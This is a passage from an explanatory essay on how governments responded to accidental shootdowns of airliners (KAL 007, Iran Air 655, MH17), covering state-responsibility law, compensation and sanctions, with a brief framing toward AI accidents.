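# How States Respond to Accidental Killings Across Borders, from KAL 007 to MH17, and What This Suggests for AI Accidents

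## What is an accident between states, and what can the injured state do about it?

Governments sometimes kill the citizens of other countries without meaning to. A missile strays over a border, a bomber crew works from an outdated map, or an air-defence crew mistakes an airliner for a warplane and fires. The three main cases are the shootdowns of Korean Air Lines flight 007 (KAL 007), Iran Air flight 655 and Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (MH17). How governments responded to these accidents is one of the few guides to how they might treat serious, unintended harm from an AI system.

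| Flight | Date | Dead | Who fired | What they took it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAL 007 | 1 September 1983 | 269 | A Soviet fighter pilot, on orders from the ground | An American reconnaissance aircraft, in his commanders' belief |
| Iran Air 655 | 3 July 1988 | 290 | The American cruiser Vincennes | An Iranian military aircraft coming to attack |
| MH17 | 17 July 2014 | 298 | The crew of a Buk missile launcher in separatist-held eastern Ukraine | Probably a Ukrainian military aircraft |

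In each case someone deliberately fired a working weapon but misidentified the target. Iran Air 655 is the clearest example, because the two governments did not dispute who fired. Iran told the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, that two missiles from the Vincennes had destroyed an airliner in Iranian airspace. The United States told the court that its ships were in combat when an unidentified aircraft approached fast and did not answer repeated radio warnings. Both accounts can be true, and the governments disagreed about how much the mistake excused.

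### Three things people call an accident

Accidental harm is harm that the responsible government did not choose, even if its forces deliberately fired at a target they had misidentified. The responsible state is the one whose forces, or forces it controlled, caused the harm, whether or not it admits this. The injured state is one whose citizens, aircraft or territory were harmed. This definition of accidental harm covers events that have little in common.

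Some accidents happen without anyone deciding to fire. In March 2022, an Indian cruise missile was accidentally launched during maintenance and landed in Pakistan. The fault in such cases lies in equipment and procedures.

Misidentification, which means mistaking a civilian target for a military one, is different because someone decided to attack. An investigator wants to know what the crew saw on their screens, what their commanders had told them to expect, and how many minutes they had to decide.

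Another kind of accident is an act by people the government did not control, such as a militia with a borrowed missile launcher. The person who fires may intend to kill, in which case the killing is an accident only from the government's point of view. MH17 is hard to classify because it combines this problem with a misidentification. A crew probably mistook the airliner for a military aircraft, and governments then argued for years about whose crew it was.

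Governments also use the word "accident" as a defense. A government that killed on purpose has a strong reason to claim it made a mistake, and an injured state that is angry enough has some reason to treat a real mistake as murder. The label a government chooses is therefore weak evidence about what happened.

### When a mistake counts as the state's own act

The general rules come from the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law. Its articles are not a treaty. Bodansky and Crook, in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, recorded that the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in December 2001 and postponed the decision on whether to adopt them.

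The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility set out what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. The obligations themselves come from other rules, such as Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which states adopted after KAL 007 to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Under article 2 of the Commission's articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation it owes.

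Intent to harm is not a third element. Unless the broken rule itself requires a state of mind, the Commission wrote, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". The rule against genocide does require intent. The Commission declined to say whether a breach generally requires carelessness or whether the act alone is enough, since that depends on the particular rule. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility by showing that it meant no harm, though it may still argue that it took all the care the rule demanded. Most of the legal argument over an honest misidentification is about how much care the rule required and whether the government took it.

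Under the legal rules of attribution, which determine when a person's act counts as the state's, whatever soldiers do in their official capacity is an act of the state, even when they disobey orders. In the leading case, two Mexican officers failed to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their rank and used means that their rank gave them. The Spanish government had argued in 1898 that any other rule would invite abuse, because outsiders usually have no way to prove whether an agent was following orders. A pilot can also put his country in breach of international law even if he follows its border law exactly.

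Attributing the conduct of armed groups outside the state is harder. Their conduct counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, but courts have disagreed about how much control that takes. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, rebels the United States had paid and supplied, the International Court of Justice refused to treat everything they did as American conduct. It required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal later preferred a looser test of "overall control", which means helping to plan and supervise a force's operations as well as paying and arming it. The International Law Commission thought the two rulings conflicted less than they appeared to, since the tribunal was trying individuals and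 had no state before it. Still, whether a state is responsible for a missile crew in separatist territory can depend on which test a court picks.

Purely private conduct does not normally count as the state's, but a government can breach its own duty by failing to act. This is relevant to companies building AI systems. Albania, for example, was responsible for mines in its waters because it knew or must have known about them and warned nobody.

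The articles also list excuses. The closest to these cases is distress, which applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save his own life or the lives of people in his care. It has mostly helped intruders. After Yugoslav air defences attacked American military aircraft in 1946, the United States insisted that its planes had crossed the border only to escape danger, and Marshal Tito forbade his forces to fire on aircraft that strayed over. A captain who shoots to save his ship might also plead distress. He would have trouble because the test is objective and the Commission excluded acts likely to create a comparable or greater peril, as firing on a full airliner probably would.

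### What the injured state may claim, and how it may press the claim

A state in breach owes reparation, which comes in three forms. Restitution means putting things back as they were, which is impossible for those killed. Compensation is money for damage that can be given a financial value, including the losses of citizens on whose behalf their government claims. Satisfaction addresses the affront to the state itself, usually through an admission of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. It can also take the form of disciplinary or criminal proceedings against the individuals at fault, or of a proper inquiry into the causes, like the one the US Navy held after one of its submarines collided with the Japanese fishing vessel Ehime Maru in 2001.

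The Commission stated that compensation is not meant to punish, and that satisfaction may not punish or humiliate. Carelessness by the injured side can also reduce the award. For example, an airline might recover less for a lost aircraft if its crew negligently flew off course.

If the responsible state refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures. These are steps, such as suspending a treaty right, that would normally be illegal but are lawful because they respond to an earlier breach. In the Commission's standard example, France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States suspended Air France's flights to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal found the response proportionate.

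The conditions are tight:

- The target must be the responsible state, and the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.
- The purpose must be to bring about an end to the breach, or reparation for it. Once the responsible state complies, the measure has to stop, so it should be reversible as far as possible.
- Force is out, and so are measures that violate fundamental human rights.
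- A state that acts on its own reading of events does so at its own risk. If it has the wrong culprit, it becomes the wrongdoer.

That last condition makes factual attribution, establishing from evidence who caused the harm, very important to both states. An injured state that acts before the evidence is in risks acting unlawfully, and a responsible state that obscures the evidence increases that risk.

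The Commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that a state could properly take countermeasures merely to extract an apology from a government that had stopped the wrongful conduct and offered compensation. A shootdown is over in minutes, so once the responsible state offers adequate compensation, the injured state has lost most of its lawful leverage for getting an admission as well.

The law of state responsibility gives the injured state no right to punish, but it leaves wide room for retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but legal. The state can recall an ambassador, cut off voluntary aid, or impose an embargo that no treaty rules out. It needs no proof of a breach to take these steps, and it may take them simply out of anger.

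### Money without an admission

An ex gratia payment is money that a state pays without admitting a legal duty to pay it. Reparation follows from a breach, so a state that pays it concedes the breach. An ex gratia payment involves no such concession, even if the sum looks just like compensation. Its size is whatever the payer and the other side agree on.

In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed its search and clean-up costs under treaties and general legal principles. In April 1981 the two governments settled for 3 million Canadian dollars, about half the claim. The payment was ex gratia, meaning the Soviet Union made it without admitting liability, and there was no ruling on Canada's legal claim.

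Lawyers raised the same option within weeks of the Iran Air shootdown. Some of those interviewed for the Christian Science Monitor's *Legal precedents exist for US compensating Iran Air victims* thought the United States could pay the relatives without admitting liability or assigning blame. Andreas Lowenfeld, who taught aviation law at New York University, called payment a moral responsibility because the passengers were innocent, regardless of how badly the two governments got on.

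Ex gratia settlements may also leave out an apology, which the Commission noted may not be called for in such cases. These payments give later cases little to rely on. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) dismissed the eventual Iran Air settlement as uninteresting for the law of state responsibility because it was ex gratia. A long run of such payments is good evidence that states find it wise to pay, but not that they think the law requires it.

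### Telling the outcomes apart

Four things can follow an accidental killing: punishment, compensation, denial and escalation. Each term can be read broadly or narrowly, so each needs a test that an outsider can apply.

- Punishment has occurred if someone imposes a cost on the responsible state, or on the people who fired, over and above money for the victims, and gives the killing as the reason. Sanctions, flight bans, expulsions of diplomats and convictions count. Condemnation alone does not. A lawyer might file the same measure under countermeasures or retorsion, but for this test the legal name is irrelevant.
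- Compensation has occurred if money from the responsible state reaches the families or the injured state. Offers, unpaid judgments and the airline's insurance do not qualify. Whether the money was ex gratia or reparation is a separate fact to record.
- Denial means that the responsible government publicly contradicts the evidence about what happened, for instance by claiming that its forces never fired or that the airliner really was a military aircraft. A government that admits the shot and rejects legal liability is not in denial. Without that line nearly every state would be.
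- Escalation is a response that raises the level of conflict, and the sign to look for is force: an attack, or a movement of forces that threatens one, in answer to the killing. Sanctions and angry speeches fall short. This is the hardest test to apply in the middle of a war, when next month's attack may have some other cause.

Several of these can occur in the same case. A government may deny responsibility for years and then pay, and families may accept the money and keep pressing for a trial.

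### Threatening a penalty for something nobody chose

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to punish it afterwards. It works on people who are choosing whether to act, because they can weigh the punishment against what they would gain. A captain who believes that a fighter is about to attack his ship does not consider the penalty for killing 290 passengers, because he does not know he is firing at them, and if he did know, he would not fire even without the threat.

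A penalty can therefore help prevent accidents only by making a government more careful about earlier decisions, such as how to train crews, whether to fit equipment that picks up civilian air traffic communications, when to close airspace, and whom to trust with a long-range missile.

Economists who study accident law have a simple model of this. Let *c* be what a government spends on care, *p(c)* the chance of a shootdown at that level of spending, *L* the penalty, and *q* the chance that it is imposed after a shootdown. A government that considers only its own costs picks the *c* that minimizes *c* + *q* × *p(c)* × *L*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a navy has a 1 in 100 chance each year of destroying an airliner, and that a better identification system costing $20 million a year would halve it. If the penalty is certain, it must exceed $4 billion before the system pays for itself.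 If the chance is even, it must exceed $8 billion. Real governments also care about the dead, their reputation and preventing another shootdown, so the model understates their motives for taking care. It does suggest that modest payments alone are unlikely to change how a navy equips its ships.

*The Bill Comes Due on Iran Air 655*, a 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, came closest to this argument in the public debate of the time. It favoured strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault. The article conceded that this standard might hurt the US Navy's pride but predicted that it would make civilian flying safer. That is a reasonable guess, but the article cited no record of past penalties to support it.

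Two things could make the prediction wrong. Taking more care can put a crew in danger, because a crew that waits to be sure may wait too long. In May 1987, fourteen months before the Vincennes fired, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, apparently also by mistake, and killed 37 of its crew. The Stark had not fired a shot. Any captain in the Gulf the following summer knew about that, and it would have mattered more to him than a bill the Treasury might one day have to pay.

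The other problem is *q*, because a government can lower its expected penalty either by spending on care or by making the culprit hard to identify. Hiding a launcher is cheaper than retraining an air-defence force, and a heavier penalty increases the incentive to do both.

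## How did the Soviet Union and the United States respond to the KAL 007 shootdown?

KAL 007 left New York for Seoul on 31 August 1983 and stopped at Anchorage, Alaska, to refuel and change crews. It took off again at 13:00 GMT and began to drift north of its route almost at once. Five and a half hours later, when it was already 1 September in the Far East, a Soviet fighter shot it down near the island of Sakhalin. Of the 269 people aboard, 105 were Korean, 62 American and 28 Japanese.

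### The night of the shootdown

The best evidence about the shootdown comes from the airliner's recorders and from tapes of the Soviet command posts, which Russia handed over in 1993. The journalist Murray Sayle used them to reconstruct it in *Closing the File on Flight 007* (1993).

The airliner had three inertial navigation units, which track an aircraft's position without outside signals and could have steered it to Seoul. Three minutes after take-off, the captain, Chun Byung-in, instead set the autopilot to follow the magnetic compass, and it did so for the rest of the flight. Korean Air Lines required its pilots to check their heading against a ground radio beacon before engaging the inertial system, but the Anchorage beacon was down for maintenance. Other pilots ignored the rule that night, but Chun seems to have obeyed it, intending to switch to the inertial system later.

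Captain Chun may have forgotten to switch the autopilot to inertial navigation. He may also have turned the switch about 175 miles short of the next beacon, at Bethel in western Alaska, without effect. The inertial system could take over only if the aircraft was within 7.5 nautical miles of its planned track, and by then it was probably just outside that limit. Two small panels would have shown amber instead of green. Chun had flown eighty hours that month, and on the cockpit tape his crew yawn and chat about changing money.

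An American RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft based on the Boeing 707, had been circling off the Kamchatka Peninsula that night to monitor a Soviet missile test. Soviet radar operators were following it as track 6065. It faded from their screens as it turned for home, and when KAL 007 appeared in roughly the same area, they gave it the same number. At least four fighters took off to intercept KAL 007 as it crossed Kamchatka, but they ran short of fuel and had to turn back. The Kamchatka command post then warned Sakhalin to expect an intruder "provisionally identified as an RC-135".

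Several Soviet officers had doubts about what the aircraft over Sakhalin was. General Kamenski, who commanded the Far Eastern Air Force, said they must find out, since it might be "some civilian craft or God knows who". "What civilian?" replied General Kornukov, the sector commander. He said it had come in from the ocean without identifying itself, and he meant to attack it if it crossed the border. A lieutenant colonel reasoned that an aircraft without lights could not be an airliner. But the fighter pilot, Major Gennadi Osipovich, had already reported flashing lights. When Kornukov heard about them, he ordered Osipovich to rock his wings and force the aircraft to land.

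Osipovich fired a warning burst of cannon shells, but the airliner's crew could not see it. When the airliner climbed to save fuel, he took this for evasion. The plane was seconds from neutral waters when Kornukov ordered him to destroy it. Osipovich fired two missiles. At least one hit at 18:26 GMT, and the airliner crashed into the sea twelve minutes later.

### Does the word "accident" fit?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, concluded in the *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* of its 1993 report that the ground controllers had assumed they were shooting down an RC-135. It is less clear what the pilot, Osipovich, believed. In 1991 he told the Soviet newspaper Izvestia that he had intercepted American military aircraft more than a thousand times and that this plane looked like none of them. He also said he had never studied foreign airliners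 and had not imagined he was firing at one. In 1996 he told the New York Times that he had seen two rows of windows and known the plane was a civilian Boeing, but that this meant nothing to him because such a plane could easily be put to military use.

He made both statements years later, and they are hard to reconcile. On the tape, when his controller asked whether he could tell the aircraft's type, he answered "Unclear". Only he could see the aircraft, and if the 1996 version is right, he withheld information that might have saved it.

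Even so, the killing meets the definition of accidental harm, because nothing suggests that the Soviet government or the generals on Sakhalin chose to kill airline passengers. It was still a very careless accident. Sayle put much of the blame on two Soviet laws, passed in November 1982 and May 1983, that directed border forces to use weapons against an intruder they could not stop by other means, without requiring them to identify it first. He thought this made the outcome inevitable. That seems too strong, because the generals argued about whether the aircraft was civilian, which suggests that the answer mattered to them.

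### The Soviet account changes

American officials quoted the Soviet statements as they came out, in documents now in the Reagan Library's *KAL Massacre II*. On 1 September the news agency TASS reported that an unidentified plane without navigation lights had twice entered Soviet airspace. TASS said fighters had tried to guide it to an airfield, but it had continued "in the direction of the Sea of Japan". The next day TASS added that a fighter had fired warning shots with tracer shells. On 5 September General Semyon Romanov, chief of staff of the air defence forces, conceded that the plane had crashed but still insisted that its lights had been off.

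The Soviet government admitted on 6 September that its forces had shot down the airliner. It said they had taken the aircraft for a spy plane and would do the same again in similar circumstances. In a speech in Madrid the next day, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that "the borders of the Soviet Union are sacred", as quoted that evening on the American news programme The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, later claimed to have proof that the flight was a planned American intelligence operation.

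The Soviet government then stopped denying that it had shot down the airliner and claimed instead that the plane had been spying. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the United Nations, pointed out that this defence contradicted itself, because Soviet officials were also claiming that their pilot had mistaken the airliner for a different spy plane.

Soviet leaders may have believed the charge that the airliner was spying when they made it in September 1983, but by late November they had good reason to doubt it. Sayle's account of the search relies on the Izvestia journalist Andrei Illesh, who tracked down the divers and others involved. In mid-October the divers found the wreckage at 565 feet and brought up the flight recorders. They found no spying equipment. Soviet trawlers kept American and Japanese search ships away, and someone threw a decoy sound beacon into the sea to mislead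 them.

Experts from the defence ministry, the KGB and the civil aviation ministry analysed the tapes from KAL 007's flight recorders. In documents dated 18 November 1983, they told the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, that they had not obtained "outright proof" of an intelligence mission. The recordings showed a constant compass heading, a steady altitude and innocent cockpit talk. The experts advised him to keep the recorders from ICAO and to conceal that the Soviet Union had them. This stayed secret until October 1992, when Izvestia published the documents. Russia gave the tapes to ICAO the following January.

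The Soviet government does not seem to have punished anyone openly for the deaths. Romanov, the first Soviet official to raise the possibility that the airliner had been mistaken for an RC-135, lost his post and killed himself in May 1984. Izvestia's reporters could not tell whether his offence was speaking out of turn or failing to stop the airliner as it crossed Kamchatka. General Ivan Tretyak, who gave the final order according to both the tapes and Izvestia, later commanded all Soviet air defences.

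### What Washington claimed and what it knew

The United States could quickly challenge the first Soviet account because Japanese ground stations had recorded the fighter pilots' radio transmissions. Secretary of State George Shultz announced the shootdown on 1 September, and President Ronald Reagan played an extract from the recording on television on 5 September. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador to the UN, played the tape to the Security Council on 6 September, the day Moscow admitted firing. She later said that the disclosure had forced the admission, which is consistent with the timing.

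The tape, however, contained the pilots' voices but none of the replies from the ground, so nobody in New York could hear the generals calling the target military or wondering whether it was. The Americans could prove who fired, but they lacked the replies that would have explained why.

Reagan called the shootdown a massacre and a "crime against humanity", and told viewers that no pilot could have mistaken a 747 for anything but a civilian airliner. Yet a White House statement on 4 September had said that the Soviets at first identified the aircraft as an RC-135, though it added that a mistaken identification "stretches the imagination".

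American intelligence officials quickly concluded that the Soviets did not realise they were shooting at an airliner, according to documents released in January 1988 and reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. The journalist Seymour Hersh's 1986 book *The Target Is Destroyed* had already described Air Force intelligence analysts who reached this view early but could not get the administration to adopt it. Paul Cleveland, then deputy head of the American embassy in Seoul, told the diplomatic oral-history archive ADST that he had gone over the evidence with the intelligence director of the US command in Korea, a brigadier general, and both thought the shootdown was a tragic error. Cleveland disliked Reagan's speech because the embassy had already reached that view. He gave this account more than a decade later, when the answer was known, but the released documents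 support it.

It is less clear whether anyone had told Reagan of this conclusion before he spoke. His officials did soften their claims slightly. On 2 September an American diplomat called the shootdown "deliberate murder" at the Security Council and said the pilot had clearly identified a civilian airliner. Four days later Kirkpatrick said that the pilot either knew this or fired without caring what he would hit. She also said that he had mentioned no warning shots. On 11 September, after government linguists had replayed the tape hundreds of times, the State Department corrected the transcript to include the words "I am firing cannon bursts".

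The correction did not vindicate the Soviet Union, since the airliner's crew had plainly noticed nothing. Still, three in five Americans polled that month thought their government was withholding important information about the disaster.

### Harsh words and limited sanctions

Reagan set out the official response in a directive that his national security adviser sent to senior officials on 6 September. The text, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 102*, states that punishing the Soviet Union and making it pay compensation would deter similar attacks and raise the consequences of committing them. It also presents the killing as a chance to damage the Soviet Union's image as a peacemaker. It contains no measure on grain or the arms talks in Geneva.

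| Issue | What Reagan did |
|---|---|
| Aeroflot, the Soviet state airline | Kept an existing ban on its flights, asked regulators to stop its US ticket sales and closed its offices |
| US-Soviet transport agreement | Declined to renew it |
| Talks on new consulates and cultural exchanges | Suspended them |
| Nuclear arms talks in Geneva | Sent his negotiators back |
| Shultz's meeting with Gromyko in Madrid | Let it go ahead |
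| Expelling KGB officers | Considered it and dropped it |
| Freezing Soviet assets | Turned it down |
| Grain sales | Left in force the agreement that the two governments had signed in August |

The toughest-sounding measure, the ban on Aeroflot flights to the United States, had little effect on Moscow because Reagan had already barred the airline in January 1982 over the crackdown in Poland. The ban on ticket sales and the office closures were new punishments, but minor ones.

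The United States deliberately limited its response. The Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted to cancel Shultz's meeting with Gromyko in Madrid and, according to a State Department colleague of Shultz's, to freeze Soviet assets and halt all arms negotiations. Shultz disagreed, and Reagan sided with him. In memoirs quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Shultz recalled that Reagan telephoned him to ask about expelling KGB officers. Shultz answered that Moscow would retaliate in kind, which would hurt an open society more, and that the administration did not want to turn the shootdown into "a U.S.-Soviet issue". In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote on 6 September that some advisers opposed the Madrid meeting but that Shultz should go and "eyeball" Gromyko about the plane.

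Reagan also used anger over the shootdown to seek support at home for measures that did not punish the Soviet Union for the deaths. In his television address, he invoked a late senator's support for the MX nuclear missile and asked Congress to consider Soviet aggression when it voted on defence. Five days later, he cited the shootdown when he asked for more money for American radio stations that broadcast to the Soviet bloc.

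The United States wanted other countries to apply most of the pressure. Its plan for carrying out the directive, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume IV, Soviet Union*, was to isolate Soviet aviation for an initial 60 to 90 days without seeming to be ahead of its allies. Canada suspended Aeroflot's landing rights for 60 days, while several West European governments settled for two weeks. The international pilots' federation recommended a 60-day ban on flights to Moscow. American officials welcomed this and planned to keep in touch with pilots' groups, but insisted that any boycott remain a private initiative.

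The United States and its partners proposed a draft Security Council resolution that deplored the destruction of the airliner, recognized a right to appropriate compensation and asked the Secretary-General to investigate within 14 days. A majority supported it on 12 September, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Kirkpatrick said in her speech that day that if Moscow had admitted "a terrible mistake", offered compensation and joined a review, the consequences would have been contained and relations between states would not have suffered. She had an interest in saying so, and the claim can't be tested, but it suggests that the American government was by then angrier about the cover-up than about the shootdown itself.

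The White House had said that the length of the aviation sanctions would depend partly on whether Moscow gave a full account, apologized and paid compensation. Aeroflot resumed flights to the United States in April 1986, although Moscow had not apologized or paid.

### Who paid the families

On the morning of the veto, John Kelly, an American official, presented a Soviet diplomat in Washington with a note demanding compensation for the American dead. He also presented a second note on behalf of South Korea, which had no diplomatic relations with Moscow. The diplomat refused both notes, and Kelly rejected his refusal of the American one.

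State Department planners thought that suing the Soviet Union in the International Court of Justice would have only symbolic value, because Moscow did not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. They still saw some use in proposing it, since Moscow would then have to reject impartial scrutiny in public. There is no sign that the Soviet Union or Russia ever paid the victims' families anything.

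The Soviet Union paid the families nothing, and those who sued sought damages from Korean Air Lines, whose plane had strayed off course. An agreement among carriers capped the airline's liability at $75,000 a passenger unless the families could prove wilful misconduct, and the US Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Chan v. Korean Air Lines* (1989). Later that year a federal jury in Washington found wilful misconduct by the crew, which lifted the cap, and awarded $50 million in punitive damages. An appeals court threw out the punitive award in 1991 but upheld the finding of misconduct, so families could still claim for their actual losses.

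### Did the shootdown feed the war scare?

Some accounts link the KAL 007 shootdown to the fear of nuclear war in the autumn of 1983. That fear centred on Able Archer, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November that simulated escalation to nuclear war. Some Soviet officials may have thought the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The shootdown damaged relations. Reagan had sent Andropov a private letter in July, and Thomas Simons, who ran the State Department's Soviet desk, told the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that both sides had been loosening up that summer. He thought KAL 007 froze the relationship into 1984, an election year.

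It is much harder to show that the shootdown caused the war scare. The KGB had been running Operation RYaN, its search for signs of an American first strike, since 1981. New American missiles were due in Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation cited their arrival when it walked out of the Geneva talks on intermediate-range missiles. Historians also disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were during Able Archer.

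Tension's effect on the shootdown is easier to trace than the shootdown's effect on tension. In April 1983 US Navy fighters had flown over a small island in the Kurils that the Soviet Union held and Japan claimed. Moscow protested, and Soviet officers mentioned the overflight in their conversations on the night of the shootdown. Tension helped make Kornukov suspicious of a radar blip. Neither side used or threatened force over the passengers' deaths, so there was no escalation in the sense relevant here.

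### Two investigations and a new treaty clause

ICAO investigated in 1983 without the flight recorders. Its December report found no sign that the crew knew they were off course. It listed several possible causes of the deviation, including flying on a constant compass heading and entering the wrong starting position into the navigation units. It also found that Soviet authorities had assumed the airliner was an intelligence aircraft and had not made exhaustive efforts to identify it. In March 1984, the ICAO Council condemned the use of force against the airliner.

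While the Soviet Union hid the flight recorders, outside investigators could not confirm why the airliner had strayed off course. American air-safety investigators who briefed the Seoul embassy favoured the explanation that the crew had made a typing mistake, which turned out to be wrong. Spy-flight theories filled at least seven books and five major television programmes. When ICAO reopened the inquiry in 1993, the tapes confirmed that the plane had been following a constant compass heading, and the investigators again found nothing to suggest that the crew knew where they were.

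Some American evidence was also missing. A military radar in Alaska had tracked the airliner off course as far as Bethel, but the US Air Force reused the tape soon after the shootdown. American representatives told ICAO that the radar crews had not realised that an airliner was off course. Sayle judged a charge of tampering "not proved", which seems fair.

ICAO guidance already advised pilots intercepting airliners never to use weapons. A Soviet representative had helped to expand that guidance after a Soviet fighter hit another Korean airliner in 1978, killing two passengers. Guidance is weaker than a treaty, so after KAL 007 many governments wanted the rule in the Chicago Convention. An extraordinary session of ICAO's Assembly unanimously adopted it as Article 3 bis on 10 May 1984.

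The article has four parts:

- States recognize that every state "must refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against ...". An interception must not endanger the lives of those on board. This does not alter states' rights and duties under the UN Charter.
- A state may order an aircraft to land if it is flying over its territory without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to think that someone is using it for purposes inconsistent with the Convention.
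- Civil aircraft must obey such orders, and states must make disobedience punishable by severe penalties.
- States must prohibit the deliberate misuse of their own civil aircraft.

The second and fourth parts addressed some states' fear of spy flights. Because states "recognize" the duty in the first part, many lawyers read it as stating a rule that already bound every state in 1983. The rule makes no exception for an honest misidentification and sets no penalty for a breach. The reference to the Charter preserves the right of self-defence, so a government whose forces believed they were under attack could still argue that they acted in self-defence. Ratification was slow, and the article came into force only on 1 October 1998.

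## How did the United States and Iran respond when the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655?

The crew of the Vincennes saw Iran Air 655 only as a symbol on the screens of Aegis, the cruiser's radar and computer system, whereas the Soviet pilot who shot down KAL 007 could see the airliner's lights. Of the three main cases, this one comes closest to an error made through automation. Aegis also recorded its data, so investigators could compare what the system had measured with what the crew believed.

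Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He was on the staff of Central Command, which ran American operations in the Gulf, so he was judging his own organisation. His timeline rests largely on the ship's data tapes, so it deserves more trust than his verdicts on blame.

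### A gun battle and a late flight

The US Navy had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf since 1987, while Iran and Iraq attacked shipping as part of their war. Under new rules issued after the attack on the Stark, American captains did not have to wait for the other side to fire first. In April 1988 American forces sank or badly damaged three Iranian warships in one day. By July there were intelligence warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

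Early on 3 July the American frigate Montgomery reported 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to look, and at 9:45 local time the helicopter crew reported that some of the boats had fired at them. Captain Will Rogers took the Vincennes towards the boats at high speed, with the Montgomery under his command. At 10:13 both ships opened fire on boats that seemed to be closing in.

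Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes behind schedule, and headed towards the ships. At 10:20 one of the cruiser's two guns jammed. The cruiser turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and the turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information center, where Rogers was directing the fight.

The airliner was in the air for seven minutes. The Aegis tapes and the crew's reports began to diverge about halfway through.

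| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | New contact at 47 nautical miles, with a transponder code that airliners use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, same code | Announced a military code and an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
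| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet and climbing | Rogers held his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Began to report falling altitude |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Fired two missiles; that evening the ship reported a target at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots |

At 10:21 one officer had noticed the aircraft climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Nobody else in the room questioned the aircraft's identification as an F-14.

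### The wrong code and the imagined descent

A transponder answers a radar signal with a code. Throughout its flight, Iran Air 655 sent code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But one operator on the Vincennes also reported code 1100 in Mode II, which only military aircraft use. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

That code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator was reading codes on a separate device, which picked up signals from one spot until he moved it by hand. Fogarty found that the operator had pointed the device at the airliner as it took off, then left it aimed at that spot for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so a transponder signal from the airfield could have reached the ship. The main Aegis computers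 never attached a military code to the airliner's track.

The crew's mistaken belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The sailor who passed track data to the officers told them repeatedly, eventually shouting, that it was losing altitude, although his console would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced he is under attack may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the sailor read out the range, which was falling, and others took it for altitude. Several of the crew remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

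Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* gives another explanation, that the computer had changed the airliner's track number. Aegis first called it 4474, then switched to 4131, the number used by the frigate Sides. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he supposedly got accurate information about the jet rather than the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a related fault, two aircraft sharing one number at the same time. But his log shows an operator calling up 4474 at 10:22 and finding an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the ship later reported for the airliner. The mix-up may well explain the wrong speed, but an airport's history page is weak evidence of what Rogers asked.

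Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare adviser, who passed on the report that the plane was descending as fact without checking his own console. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought this report might have been pivotal in the decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked.

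Crowe has a point, but the captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, saw the same aircraft and judged it no threat. He considered its course, its lack of radar emissions, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His decision was also easier, because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not in a gunfight.

### Nine warnings

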